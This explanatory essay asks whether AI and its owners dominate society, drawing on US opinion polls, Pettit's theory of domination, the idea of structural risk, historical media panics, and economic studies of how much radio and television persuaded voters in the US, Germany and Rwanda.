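# Does AI dominate society and human choice? Structural risk and overstated fear

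## What does it mean to say that AI dominates society and human choice?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as answering questions, translating, recognising faces or choosing which video a viewer sees next. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, such systems have spread into search engines, offices, schools and phones, and a small number of companies build the most capable of them. As AI has spread, critics have complained that it and the companies behind it now dominate society, meaning that they increasingly decide what other people see, think and do. Some of these critics mean this as a warning about democracy. Sceptics consider it the same alarm that people once raised about novels, radio and television.

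### How much control people think they have

The most direct measurement of the feeling comes from Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, which surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It asked how much control people think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". In response, 40% answered "not too much" and 17% "none", so 57% felt they had little or no control. Another 30% said they had some, and only 13% a great deal or quite a bit. When asked how they felt about their control over how AI is used in their lives, 61% wanted more, 17% were comfortable with what they had and 21% were not sure. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so the figures should be a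 fair guide to the country as a whole.

Pew had also asked Americans both questions in August 2024. Over the ten months between the surveys, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 47%, but the share who felt they had little or no control hardly changed (59% to 57%). The share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61%, mostly because fewer people were unsure.

People who answer "not too much" may be describing their situation accurately rather than expressing fear. A person whose bank screens payments with AI and whose employer uses it to sort job applications has little say in whether AI affects their life.

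A different question got very different answers. In June 2026 Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported a poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 79% were confident that they control technology and 20% thought that technology controls them, about the same split as nearly 30 years earlier. The question was about technology in general, which may have made people think of a phone they can put down. But in the same poll 52% saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Evidently many people feel in control of their own devices but uneasy about the companies that supply them.

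Newer surveys measure people's general mood about AI better than their sense of control over it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed near that level since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before, and that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. One interviewee,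 a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving lorries to take his job, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Four claims in one word

The truck driver was talking about his livelihood. Someone else who says AI dominates may mean search results, or a handful of very rich companies. The word covers at least four claims, and people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

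**AI is everywhere.** This claim is largely true. Someone who searches for the cause of a rash may see an AI-written summary above the links without asking for one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read such summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Fewer, 49%, said they used chatbots, which people have to seek out. AI is widespread enough to affect a great many people, but these figures don't show how much it affects them.

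**AI influences choices.** If a man asks a chatbot which of two washing machines to buy and its recommendation changes his choice, AI has influenced him. Friends, advertisers and newspapers also influence people every day, so the interesting questions about AI's influence are how large it is, whether people can notice it, and whether it pushes millions of them in the same direction.

**People depend on AI.** For example, an office might move its monthly reports to an AI tool and lose the staff who knew the old method. If the tool then fails, nobody can finish the work. Unlike influence, which concerns what people choose, dependence concerns how much they would lose by stopping. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which 31% of those with jobs said that their job requires AI. The sample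 came from an online panel without random selection, so the figure is less reliable than Pew's. The fact that these workers use AI is poor evidence that they like or trust it. Dependence can also be harmless. Households depend completely on electricity, but regulators oversee the supplier and customers can complain to them. This protection can be called contestability, meaning how easily people can challenge, leave or replace a source, supplier or decision-maker.

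**AI or its owners hold unchecked power over people.** This claim is the most serious and the hardest to establish. For example, the owner of a small hotel might get most of her bookings through an AI assistant's recommendations. The company behind the assistant then changes its rules, and the hotel disappears from the answers. Nobody explains why, there is no appeal, and her customers use no other assistant. Forecasts that AI companies will be powerful do not show that their power will be unchecked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* describes a survey in which almost 70% of respondents expected the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Such power could still be checked, as a central bank's is by a law that a parliament can change. Measures of market concentration have the same limit, because they show how few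 suppliers there are but not what restrains them.

None of the first three claims implies that AI has unchecked power. AI could also have such power without being everywhere, as a program used only by parole boards could over every prisoner they judge. The public seems to distinguish widespread use from unchecked power. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of Americans used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on parole, a loan or a job without human supervision.

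### Structural risk

If AI did threaten self-government, it could do so through misuse or accident, the two familiar kinds of risk. Misuse means that somebody uses AI for a bad end, such as faking a video of a candidate. An accident means that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), two scholars of international politics, argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves something out, because it covers only the last link in the chain of causes, the person who misused the machine or the machine that failed. A technology can also do harm earlier in the chain, by changing the incentives and pressures under which everybody acts.

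Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so a government that feared attack had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, this pushed states that were mainly defending themselves into a war few of them wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The logic holds either way, because the railways could have made war more likely even while working as intended, with no one misusing them.

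A structural risk is a danger that comes from how a technology changes incentives, power and dependence across society, without any single accident or misuse. One way to recognise it is to imagine making one malicious person kinder or one engineer more careful. That would considerably reduce an ordinary risk of misuse or accident, but a structural risk would stay roughly the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

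AI may alter the structure. If it brings increasing returns to scale, it favours big companies and may lead to monopoly, even when every company competes honestly. The existing structure may also make AI more dangerous. For example, investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

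The Uber case also shows that the categories overlap, since the crash was an accident with structural causes. A later paper, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. This is a weakness because almost any harm has some incentive behind it, so a person who calls a danger structural still has to say which incentive has changed, and how. The broadest proposed structural risk is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

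### The kindly master

Structural risk can exist without anyone in charge, but domination requires someone who is. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave "domination" its modern sense in *Republicanism* (1997), in which one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and unchecked, even if it never does.

Pettit's central example is a slave whose master, out of good nature or perhaps laziness, lets him live as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, so freedom must mean more than nobody getting in one's way. The slave does everything by the master's permission. The master may change his mind tomorrow, or die and leave the slave to a crueller heir, so a sensible slave will watch the master's moods and avoid annoying him. However well the master behaves, the slave's position would change only if there were a check on the master, such as a law that both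 of them can invoke or a real chance for the slave to walk away.

Interference can also occur without domination. Ulysses's sailors restrained him while the Sirens sang, but only because he had ordered them to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Pettit similarly thinks of good law as interference that the people subject to it control.

Influence alone is therefore not domination. A friend who talks someone out of buying a car has changed a choice, but the buyer could weigh the reasons, ask somebody else or ignore the advice. Although Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including the covert shaping of what people believe, one act of manipulation is not standing power. A chatbot that gives honest answers, and that its users can drop for a rival, may influence millions of people without its owner dominating any of them. But if the owner of a news feed could quietly push down one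 candidate's posts in the week before an election, and no court, regulator or competitor would stop it, then on Pettit's account that owner dominates its users even if it never uses that power. So a company's good conduct does not refute the charge of domination, nor does an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds prove it, though both arguments are common.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this argument. They hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. On their view, the AI companies' record matters a great deal. Pettit answers that a slave can also make interference less probable by flattering his master, and it would be odd to say that flattery makes him free. Pettit's view seems stronger, at least for political power, since constitutions limit a president's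 powers before anyone knows whether the president will abuse them.

On Pettit's account, only an agent that can decide to interfere can dominate. Current AI systems may or may not be such agents, but the companies and governments that run them clearly are, and the charge of domination usually concerns them.

### What the alarm is about, and when it is a panic

Democratic autonomy is at stake, meaning citizens' ability to form their own views and their ability to steer and remove those who govern them. Either ability can fail without the other. Elections might stay honest while one company shaped most of what voters knew, or voters might think for themselves under a government that no longer needed to heed them.

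The rival explanation of the complaint is that people are panicking. A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at English seaside resorts in 1964. Newspapers described the scuffles as something close to riots. In the 1990s the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner used the term media panic for moral panics about new media, such as film, comics and video. In a media panic, the media both spread the alarm and are its object.

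Calling a fear "out of proportion" compares the alarm with the threat, so both have to be measured. A survey can measure the alarm, but until someone also measures the threat, the word "panic" is only a guess. Cohen said that calling something a moral panic does not mean that nothing happened, and there had been fights at the seaside in the case he studied.

For this reason, both explanations can be right. People might greatly overestimate a chatbot's power to change voters' minds and still be right that a few companies could cut them off from services they need. The reverse is possible too. A structural risk may also grow while the public panics about something else, such as the kind of robots seen in films.

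Surveys cannot settle any of this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July, found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, against 29% of heavy users. Using AI may relieve needless fear, but it may also be that people who already liked AI took it up, or that people who rely on it prefer not to think badly of it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University, which surveyed 1,005 adults in July 2025, found that far more of them expected AI to harm than to help human agency, the ability to act independently, but these respondents had no special means of knowing. Contentment is no better as evidence, because a slave with a kind master might well tell a pollster that he was comfortable with the amount of control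 he had.

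## Why have new media so often been feared more than they deserved?

People who call the fear of AI a panic appeal to history. Adults have worried about what novels, films, radio, comics, television and video games would do to other people, usually the young, and many of those worries now look excessive. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) tried to explain why these panics recur. Her title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push the same boulder up a hill for ever.

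### A cycle with four stages

Orben's main example is radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, and a parenting magazine of the period complained that parents were "powerless to shut it out". In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heaviest consumers were more nervous, slept worse and had poorer health. Preston saw this as a sign of harm, although children who were already nervous may simply have liked crime dramas more.

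Orben calls the first stage panic creation. It starts when a new technology takes up enough of people's time for others to notice. Many people assume that technology drives society and that little can be done to steer it, a view called technological determinism. In a survey Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who think this way readily blame the new technology for whatever already troubles them, such as youth crime in the 1950s or teenagers' mental health today.

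The second stage is political outsourcing. Politicians who attack a new medium appear to protect children, and attacking it is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. They seldom know what to do about the medium, so they ask scientists, who gain funding and attention by studying it.

In the third stage, wheel reinvention, the scientists start again from nothing. Orben argues that this happens because the field grew out of a series of practical worries and has no shared theory of how media affect people. Without one, researchers treat each technology as unlike anything before it. They begin with the crude question of whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. When the answers conflict, they ask which children, which content and which uses matter, and eventually whether troubled children seek out the technology. Film researchers were already comparing children by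 age, sex and past experience in 1933, yet smartphone research began with the crude question again.

By the fourth stage, the research has moved too slowly to guide policy, and the public turns its attention to a newer technology. Parents moved from worrying about radio to worrying about television. In Orben's account, evidence did not settle any of these fears.

Orben built her cycle from well-known examples, nearly all of them about children, and she did not count how many fears were groundless. The cycle explains how a fear could spread and fade without anyone testing it properly, but whether a particular fear was exaggerated depends on the details of the case.

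### Four alarms and what became of them

A very early complaint about a new medium appears in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that readers will seem wise while understanding little. Socrates adds that a text cannot answer questions and only repeats itself.

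In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus warns that writing will make people forgetful. Nobody acted on the warning, and Plato himself wrote it down. It was partly right, since people who can look things up do memorise less. But writing also let people check and add to what others had worked out, and they ended up knowing far more. The *Phaedrus* is poor evidence of a panic, because it records a philosopher's argument and no public alarm.

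Newspapers produced much of the public alarm over *The War of the Worlds*. On 30 October 1938 the American radio network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's play about a Martian invasion, much of it in the form of news bulletins. The next day's headlines described a terrified nation. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), a study of the event, the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard the play and that perhaps 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed", as the media historian W. Joseph Campbell recounts in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011). Even on those figures, four in five listeners stayed calm, and those who were disturbed did not necessarily panic. Campbell adds that the newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries.

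The audience may also have been smaller than Cantril's estimate of six million, which was nearly 5% of the population. The Library of Congress (2016) cites a telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening, in which only about 2% had tuned in, and most of those knew the play was fiction.

In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, Pooley and Socolow (2013) used archives to reconstruct how Cantril's study of the *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast came about. A CBS researcher wrote a questionnaire on the night of the broadcast, and interviewers began work the next morning. The psychologist Herta Herzog then interviewed frightened listeners at length. These interviews could show why people were frightened, but not how many were. The research project behind the study was short of money and publications, and its director hoped that work on the broadcast would help renew its grant. Pooley and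 Socolow conclude that Cantril exaggerated the extent of the panic. But his book's argument was subtler than its reputation suggests, because it held that reactions varied and that some listeners stayed calm because they had the "critical ability" to check what they heard.

In Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), Pooley and Socolow go further and say that almost nobody was fooled, which is probably a little too strong. Of nearly 2,000 surviving letters to Welles and the broadcasting regulator, about 27% came from frightened listeners or people who had seen others panic. Letter writers are not a representative sample, but some listeners clearly did believe the bulletins. Most of those who were frightened thought they were hearing about a German attack or a natural disaster, an understandable mistake a month after the Munich crisis. The regulator filed no complaint against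 CBS.

The campaign against comic books did far more damage. In the early 1950s more than 90% of American children read comics, some of them full of murders and robberies. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued from his own case studies that comics helped turn children into delinquents. The US Senate held televised hearings that year, and publishers responded by setting up the Comics Code Authority to censor their own work. The Authority's rules all but destroyed horror and crime comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) from CBLDF, a fund that defends comics against censorship.

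Few researchers could consult Wertham's papers until 2010. Carol Tilley, a scholar of libraries, then went to them for letters from librarians and had little interest in Wertham himself, she told Boing Boing (2013). The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* describes how his notes often did not match his book. Wertham blamed a 13-year-old girl's truancy on her admiration for crime comics and the comic-book heroine Sheena. He left out that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. He had never met her, because she was a colleague's patient. He also divided the words of one 15-year-old among what look like five different boys, and omitted the boy's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. Wertham told the Senate that he examined 500 young people a year, but Tilley found that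 his clinic admitted only 500 people under 17 in the ten years he worked there, Gizmodo reports.

Tilley's work discredits Wertham's evidence but doesn't prove that comics were harmless. However, Orben points out that adolescent aggression remained a major problem after the restrictions on comics, so comics can hardly have been its main cause.

The most recent of the four cases is the closest to AI. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British SCL group, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. When this came out in 2018, many people feared that the company had used psychological profiles to manipulate voters into electing Donald Trump and taking Britain out of the European Union. The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, seized the company's computers, and her staff reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents.

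Denham's final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), describes a more ordinary company, which mostly used free, widely available software. It advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought may have been an exaggeration. One dataset of personality measures held ten data points each on 30 million people. The company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data was not used to build the models, and staff privately doubted that the methods worked as well as their bosses said. The quiz data it received covered American voters, so it could not have used that data in the British referendum. Denham found no involvement in that campaign beyond some early enquiries.

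The abuse of data was real, though. About 300,000 people used the quiz app, but it also collected their friends' data, and Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Cambridge Analytica's director, Alexander Nix, lost the right to run a British company for seven years. A former member of the parliamentary subcommittee on disinformation objected in Byline Times (2020) that Denham's letter was narrow and left out, for example, a report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. Denham's findings make the story of a psychological super-weapon implausible, but she did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote, so they do not show that targeted advertising has no effect.

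### Five marks of a moral panic

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five marks of a moral panic in their book *Moral Panics* (1994):

- Concern: people worry more than before, and the rise shows in polls, news coverage or proposed laws.
- Hostility: they direct anger at a group that they hold responsible.
- Consensus: a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
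- Disproportion: the worry exceeds the actual danger.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and may die down just as fast.

The scare over the Martian broadcast was volatile, since the story left the front pages within days. The fear of AI has been less volatile, because the worry that Pew measured has held steady since 2023. People are clearly concerned about AI, and there is some hostility towards technology companies.

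Only disproportion refers to the danger itself. The other four marks describe the public and could all be present when a danger is real.

### What inflates fear

Newspapers had a commercial reason to exaggerate the Martian panic. Radio had taken much of their advertising during the Depression, and Pooley and Socolow argue that publishers wanted to show advertisers and regulators that broadcasters were irresponsible. Even without such a rivalry, journalists have reason to favour alarming stories, because frightening news attracts a bigger audience than reassuring news.

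Campaigners may also benefit from public fear. Wertham became the most prominent critic of comics. Orben gives the example of Senator Estes Kefauver, who made his name by investigating comics and later ran for president. A public scare can also bring researchers grants.

People who sell a technology may want others to fear it. Cambridge Analytica's clients were paying for influence over voters, so its managers had a strong incentive to make that influence sound enormous. Critics who repeated the managers' boasts as warnings gave the company free advertising.

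These incentives explain why people spread frightening stories, but not why others believe them. Others may believe them partly because of the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. One of his examples came from the Second World War, when Japanese planes dropped leaflets urging Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima not to risk their lives for white men. The army withdrew the unit, apparently because its commanders expected the leaflets to influence the soldiers, although Davison found no sign that they had.

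The effect is large. Across 32 studies with 121 separate measurements, the correlation between whom people were judging (themselves or others) and how much influence they reported averaged 0.50. If the estimates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen estimate for other people would exceed a randomly chosen estimate for oneself about four times in five. The gap was wider among students and in non-random samples, so it is probably smaller in the general public.

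People tend to think media influence others more than themselves, a pattern called the third-person effect. On average, they must be misjudging the influence on others, on themselves, or both, but the studies do not show which. They may exaggerate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. The third-person effect could explain why voters in the Fox News poll felt in control of technology themselves but feared Big Tech. An accurate view of the companies' power could also explain it.

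### AI as the next panic

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the sceptical argument in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a moral panic, and that AI now has a "full-blown" one. He sorts the alarmed into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. As SiliconANGLE (2023) explains, the Baptists are the missionaries of the panic and the Bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win by getting regulations that protect them from competitors. He counts many professional AI-risk researchers as Bootleggers because their pay depends on the alarm.

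James Lewis makes a similar argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics, and lists famine, overpopulation and peak oil among the predicted catastrophes that never came. He also blames the panics on competition for attention, which rewards frightening stories.

Andreessen and Lewis wrote mainly about extinction, unemployment and harmful content, but a sceptic can easily extend their argument to the fear that AI dominates society. Parents in the 1930s felt helpless about radio, much as many Americans now do about AI. The idea that a company can steer voters by analysing their data is familiar from the Cambridge Analytica case, where the company's methods turned out to be far more ordinary than its sales pitch suggested. Journalists still profit from frightening stories, AI companies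 profit from seeming powerful, and most people still think others are easier to fool than they are. On this view, these causes could explain all of the alarm even if AI controlled nobody.

This explains well why people might be afraid without cause, but it is weaker as evidence that they have no cause. Andreessen's suspicion of motives also applies to him, since he invests in technology companies and stands to lose from regulation. Lewis's list is also weaker than it looks. He treats a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

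### What the resemblance leaves open

If Andreessen is right that every important technology sets off a panic, then both dangerous and harmless technologies do, and the panic over AI doesn't show which kind AI is. We may still learn something from past alarms, but only if we include the warnings that proved right. Andreessen concedes part of this, writing that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about".

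Orben's cycle also creates a difficulty for the sceptics, because a fear that fades when a newer technology takes over the headlines may still have been well founded. Nobody refuted Preston's claims about radio before parents lost interest in them. Orben herself expects harmful technologies to appear sooner or later, and she complains that research is too slow to identify them in time.

In a paper in *Science* that the University of Cambridge summarises, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology firms leave much of the safety research to poorly funded outsiders, obstruct their access to data and then cite the lack of firm evidence as a reason not to regulate. Where that happens, the absence of proven harm is only weak evidence that a technology is safe.

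The older fears were also mostly about what a medium would do to its audience, such as making children violent or listeners hysterical. The claim that AI dominates society is about who controls the medium and whether anyone can check them, so evidence that audiences are hard to sway addresses only part of it. Andreessen takes this kind of power seriously. In the same essay, he predicts that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world" and warns that a small group of people is trying to decide what it may generate.

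## When did warnings about a new medium or technology prove right?

In the 1930s, Americans had a better reason to worry about radio than Orson Welles's broadcast about a Martian invasion. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from Michigan, bought airtime across the country and used it to attack bankers, Jews and President Franklin Roosevelt. About 30 million people listened every week. Economists have since estimated how many listeners he and several other broadcasters persuaded.

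### How to measure persuasion

It is hard to tell whether a broadcaster changes minds, because people mostly choose broadcasters they already agree with. Two studies from the 1940s followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that most became more convinced of what they already believed. According to *Persuasion*, a review of the evidence (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), scholars concluded from such surveys that mass communication had "minimal effects", a view that lasted for decades.

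Later researchers looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's politics, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, decides who receives a message. They compare places that received it with similar places that did not. They often express the result as a persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes. The formula is:

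f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate.
- yT and yC are the shares of people who do what the message urges, such as voting for a party. T stands for the treatment group, which had more access to the message, and C for the control group, which had less.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group that the message reached.
- y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all, so 1 − y0 is the share left to persuade.

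Suppose a new television channel supports a party and reaches 60% of people in some towns but only 20% in others. The party wins 34% of the vote in the first group of towns and 30% in the second, and would have won 28% in both without the channel. The channel's reach is 40 percentage points higher in the first group and the party's vote share is 4 points higher, or one extra vote for every ten extra people reached. But 28% of those people would have voted for the party anyway, so only 72% were left to persuade. Dividing one tenth by 0.72 gives a persuasion rate of about 14%.

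A small change in the vote can therefore come from a very persuasive message that reached few people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine letters that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only a tenth of voters received a letter, and 80% of them would have voted anyway, the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would otherwise not have voted. A broadcaster's power over an election depends on its reach as well as its persuasion rate.

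*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure often overstates the true causal rate, so published persuasion rates are probably somewhat too high. They are still useful for comparison. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, the persuasion rate was 15.6% for canvassers who knocked on doors to get people to vote and 1% for mailed cards with the same content.

### A radio priest and a cable channel

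*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) uses the location, frequency and power of Coughlin's stations to calculate the strength of his signal in each of 1,978 American counties outside the South. Signals are stronger near cities, so the paper compares counties that were otherwise alike. An increase in signal of one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average county and one with a better signal than five-sixths of the counties) cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points.

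To calculate a persuasion rate from this, Wang needed to know how much a stronger signal increased listening. A Gallup poll from April 1938 had asked people whether they listened to Coughlin regularly before the election, and the same increase in signal raised the share of regular listeners by 12.1 points. Wang estimated that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote in these counties without the broadcasts. These were the voters Coughlin could persuade, since he was urging people to vote against Roosevelt. Dividing 2.4 by 12.1, and then by 0.707, gives a persuasion rate of about 28%.

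The 28% persuasion rate is uncertain. Its standard error is 8.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 46%, and the poll relied on people's memory of what they had listened to 18 months earlier. The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without Coughlin also looks too high. It implies that Coughlin reduced Roosevelt's share by 12 points, but only 30.5% of those polled had listened regularly, and persuading 28% of them would have reduced it by about 6. This hardly affects the persuasion rate, which would rise only to 31% if the estimate were lowered to 64%.

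Other evidence supports the broad finding that Coughlin was influential. Cities with a stronger signal were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund in 1940. They were not noticeably more likely to have a branch of its predecessor in 1934, before Coughlin's broadcasts became strongly antisemitic. If these cities had simply been more sympathetic to the Nazis all along, the difference should have appeared in 1934 too.

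A similar study looked at Fox News, a conservative American television channel that started in 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times. After accounting for other differences between towns, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that which towns had it by 2000 was largely a matter of chance. They compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote was about half a percentage point higher where Fox News was available. The persuasion rate was 11.6%, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that studies of partisan news typically find rates of 10 to 20%. Half a point is small, but the 2000 election was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

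Estimates vary a good deal with the method. Wang lists a later study that puts Fox News's persuasion rate at 58% in 2000 and 27 to 28% from 2004 to 2008. The claim that partisan television sways some votes is safer than any one of these numbers.

A television channel may also have its greatest influence within a party, rather than in elections between parties, where most voters have already picked a side. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, studied the Tea Party, a right-wing movement that tried to take over the Republican Party from 2009. They used differences in Fox News's channel number across cable systems, which affect how often people come across it. More exposure did not noticeably increase attendance at the movement's first big rallies in April 2009, but in the 2010 campaign it raised donations to Tea Party candidates and their share of the vote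 in Republican primaries. The effect was concentrated among committed Republicans. A channel may therefore change which candidates voters can choose between, even if it persuades few people to switch parties.

Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's main commercial television channels when he entered politics and became prime minister in 1994. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), the economists Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that places which had received his channels early later gave his party more votes. The channels had mostly shown entertainment, so checking their news bulletins for bias in the 1980s would not have revealed this effect.

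### German radio under two governments

German radio changed its political content twice in a few years, so researchers can compare the same medium under different political control. A 1926 regulation banned political content. In 1929 the government began using radio to defend the democratic Weimar Republic, and over the next three years it gave the Nazis almost no airtime. On 30 January 1933, Adolf Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took control of broadcasting. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

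Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. In 1928, when radio was still free of politics, it had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote. In September 1930 the Nazis gained less ground where people could receive radio, and the economists estimate that the party would have won 22.3% of the vote without it, instead of 18.2%. By March 1933 the effect had reversed. The party won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio.

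The persuasion rate was 36.8% for the Weimar government's message against extremist parties and 9.8% for the Nazis' message. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio. The Nazi campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Turning people against a party is also easier than winning them over to one, because people who stay home instead of voting count as successes. The difference in rates is therefore not good evidence that democrats were the better propagandists.

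Radio's effect on German democracy reversed because control of the medium changed. In 1930 an observer could have correctly reported that radio was helping democracy, but whoever governed next would inherit the transmitters. In the second half of 1932 the government merged the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and made them carry a daily hour for ministers to speak. Hitler took control of this system a few months later, so in Pettit's terms the listeners passed from a tolerable master to a much crueller one.

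In 1924 Germany's interior minister, Karl Jarres, called for regulation of radio because he feared that uncontrolled political broadcasts could sway the masses. The state took a majority stake in the agency that produced the political news and required its editors to follow the official line. Jarres was right that radio could have great political influence, but the remedy put that influence in the hands of whoever ran the government.

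Even so, radio did not bring Hitler to power. His party won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932 after appearing on the air only three times in that campaign, and President Paul von Hindenburg then appointed him chancellor. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio explains about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933, when the Nazis also used violence and arrested Communist leaders. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, but, like Cambridge Analytica's salesmen, he had reason to exaggerate.

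Listeners' existing beliefs also mattered. In the later 1930s, stronger radio reception was associated with more deportations of Jews and more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the economists measured partly by attacks on Jews during the Black Death. In towns with historically little antisemitism, the broadcasts seem to have reduced both the deportations and the letters.

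### Hate radio in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages with good and bad radio reception, which varied almost randomly because hills blocked the signal. It measured participation by counting the people later prosecuted for violence in each village, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12 to 13% higher for each standard deviation of extra radio coverage. On this estimate, RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of the total.

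Much of the effect was on people who may never have heard the station. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 6,000 militia members to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

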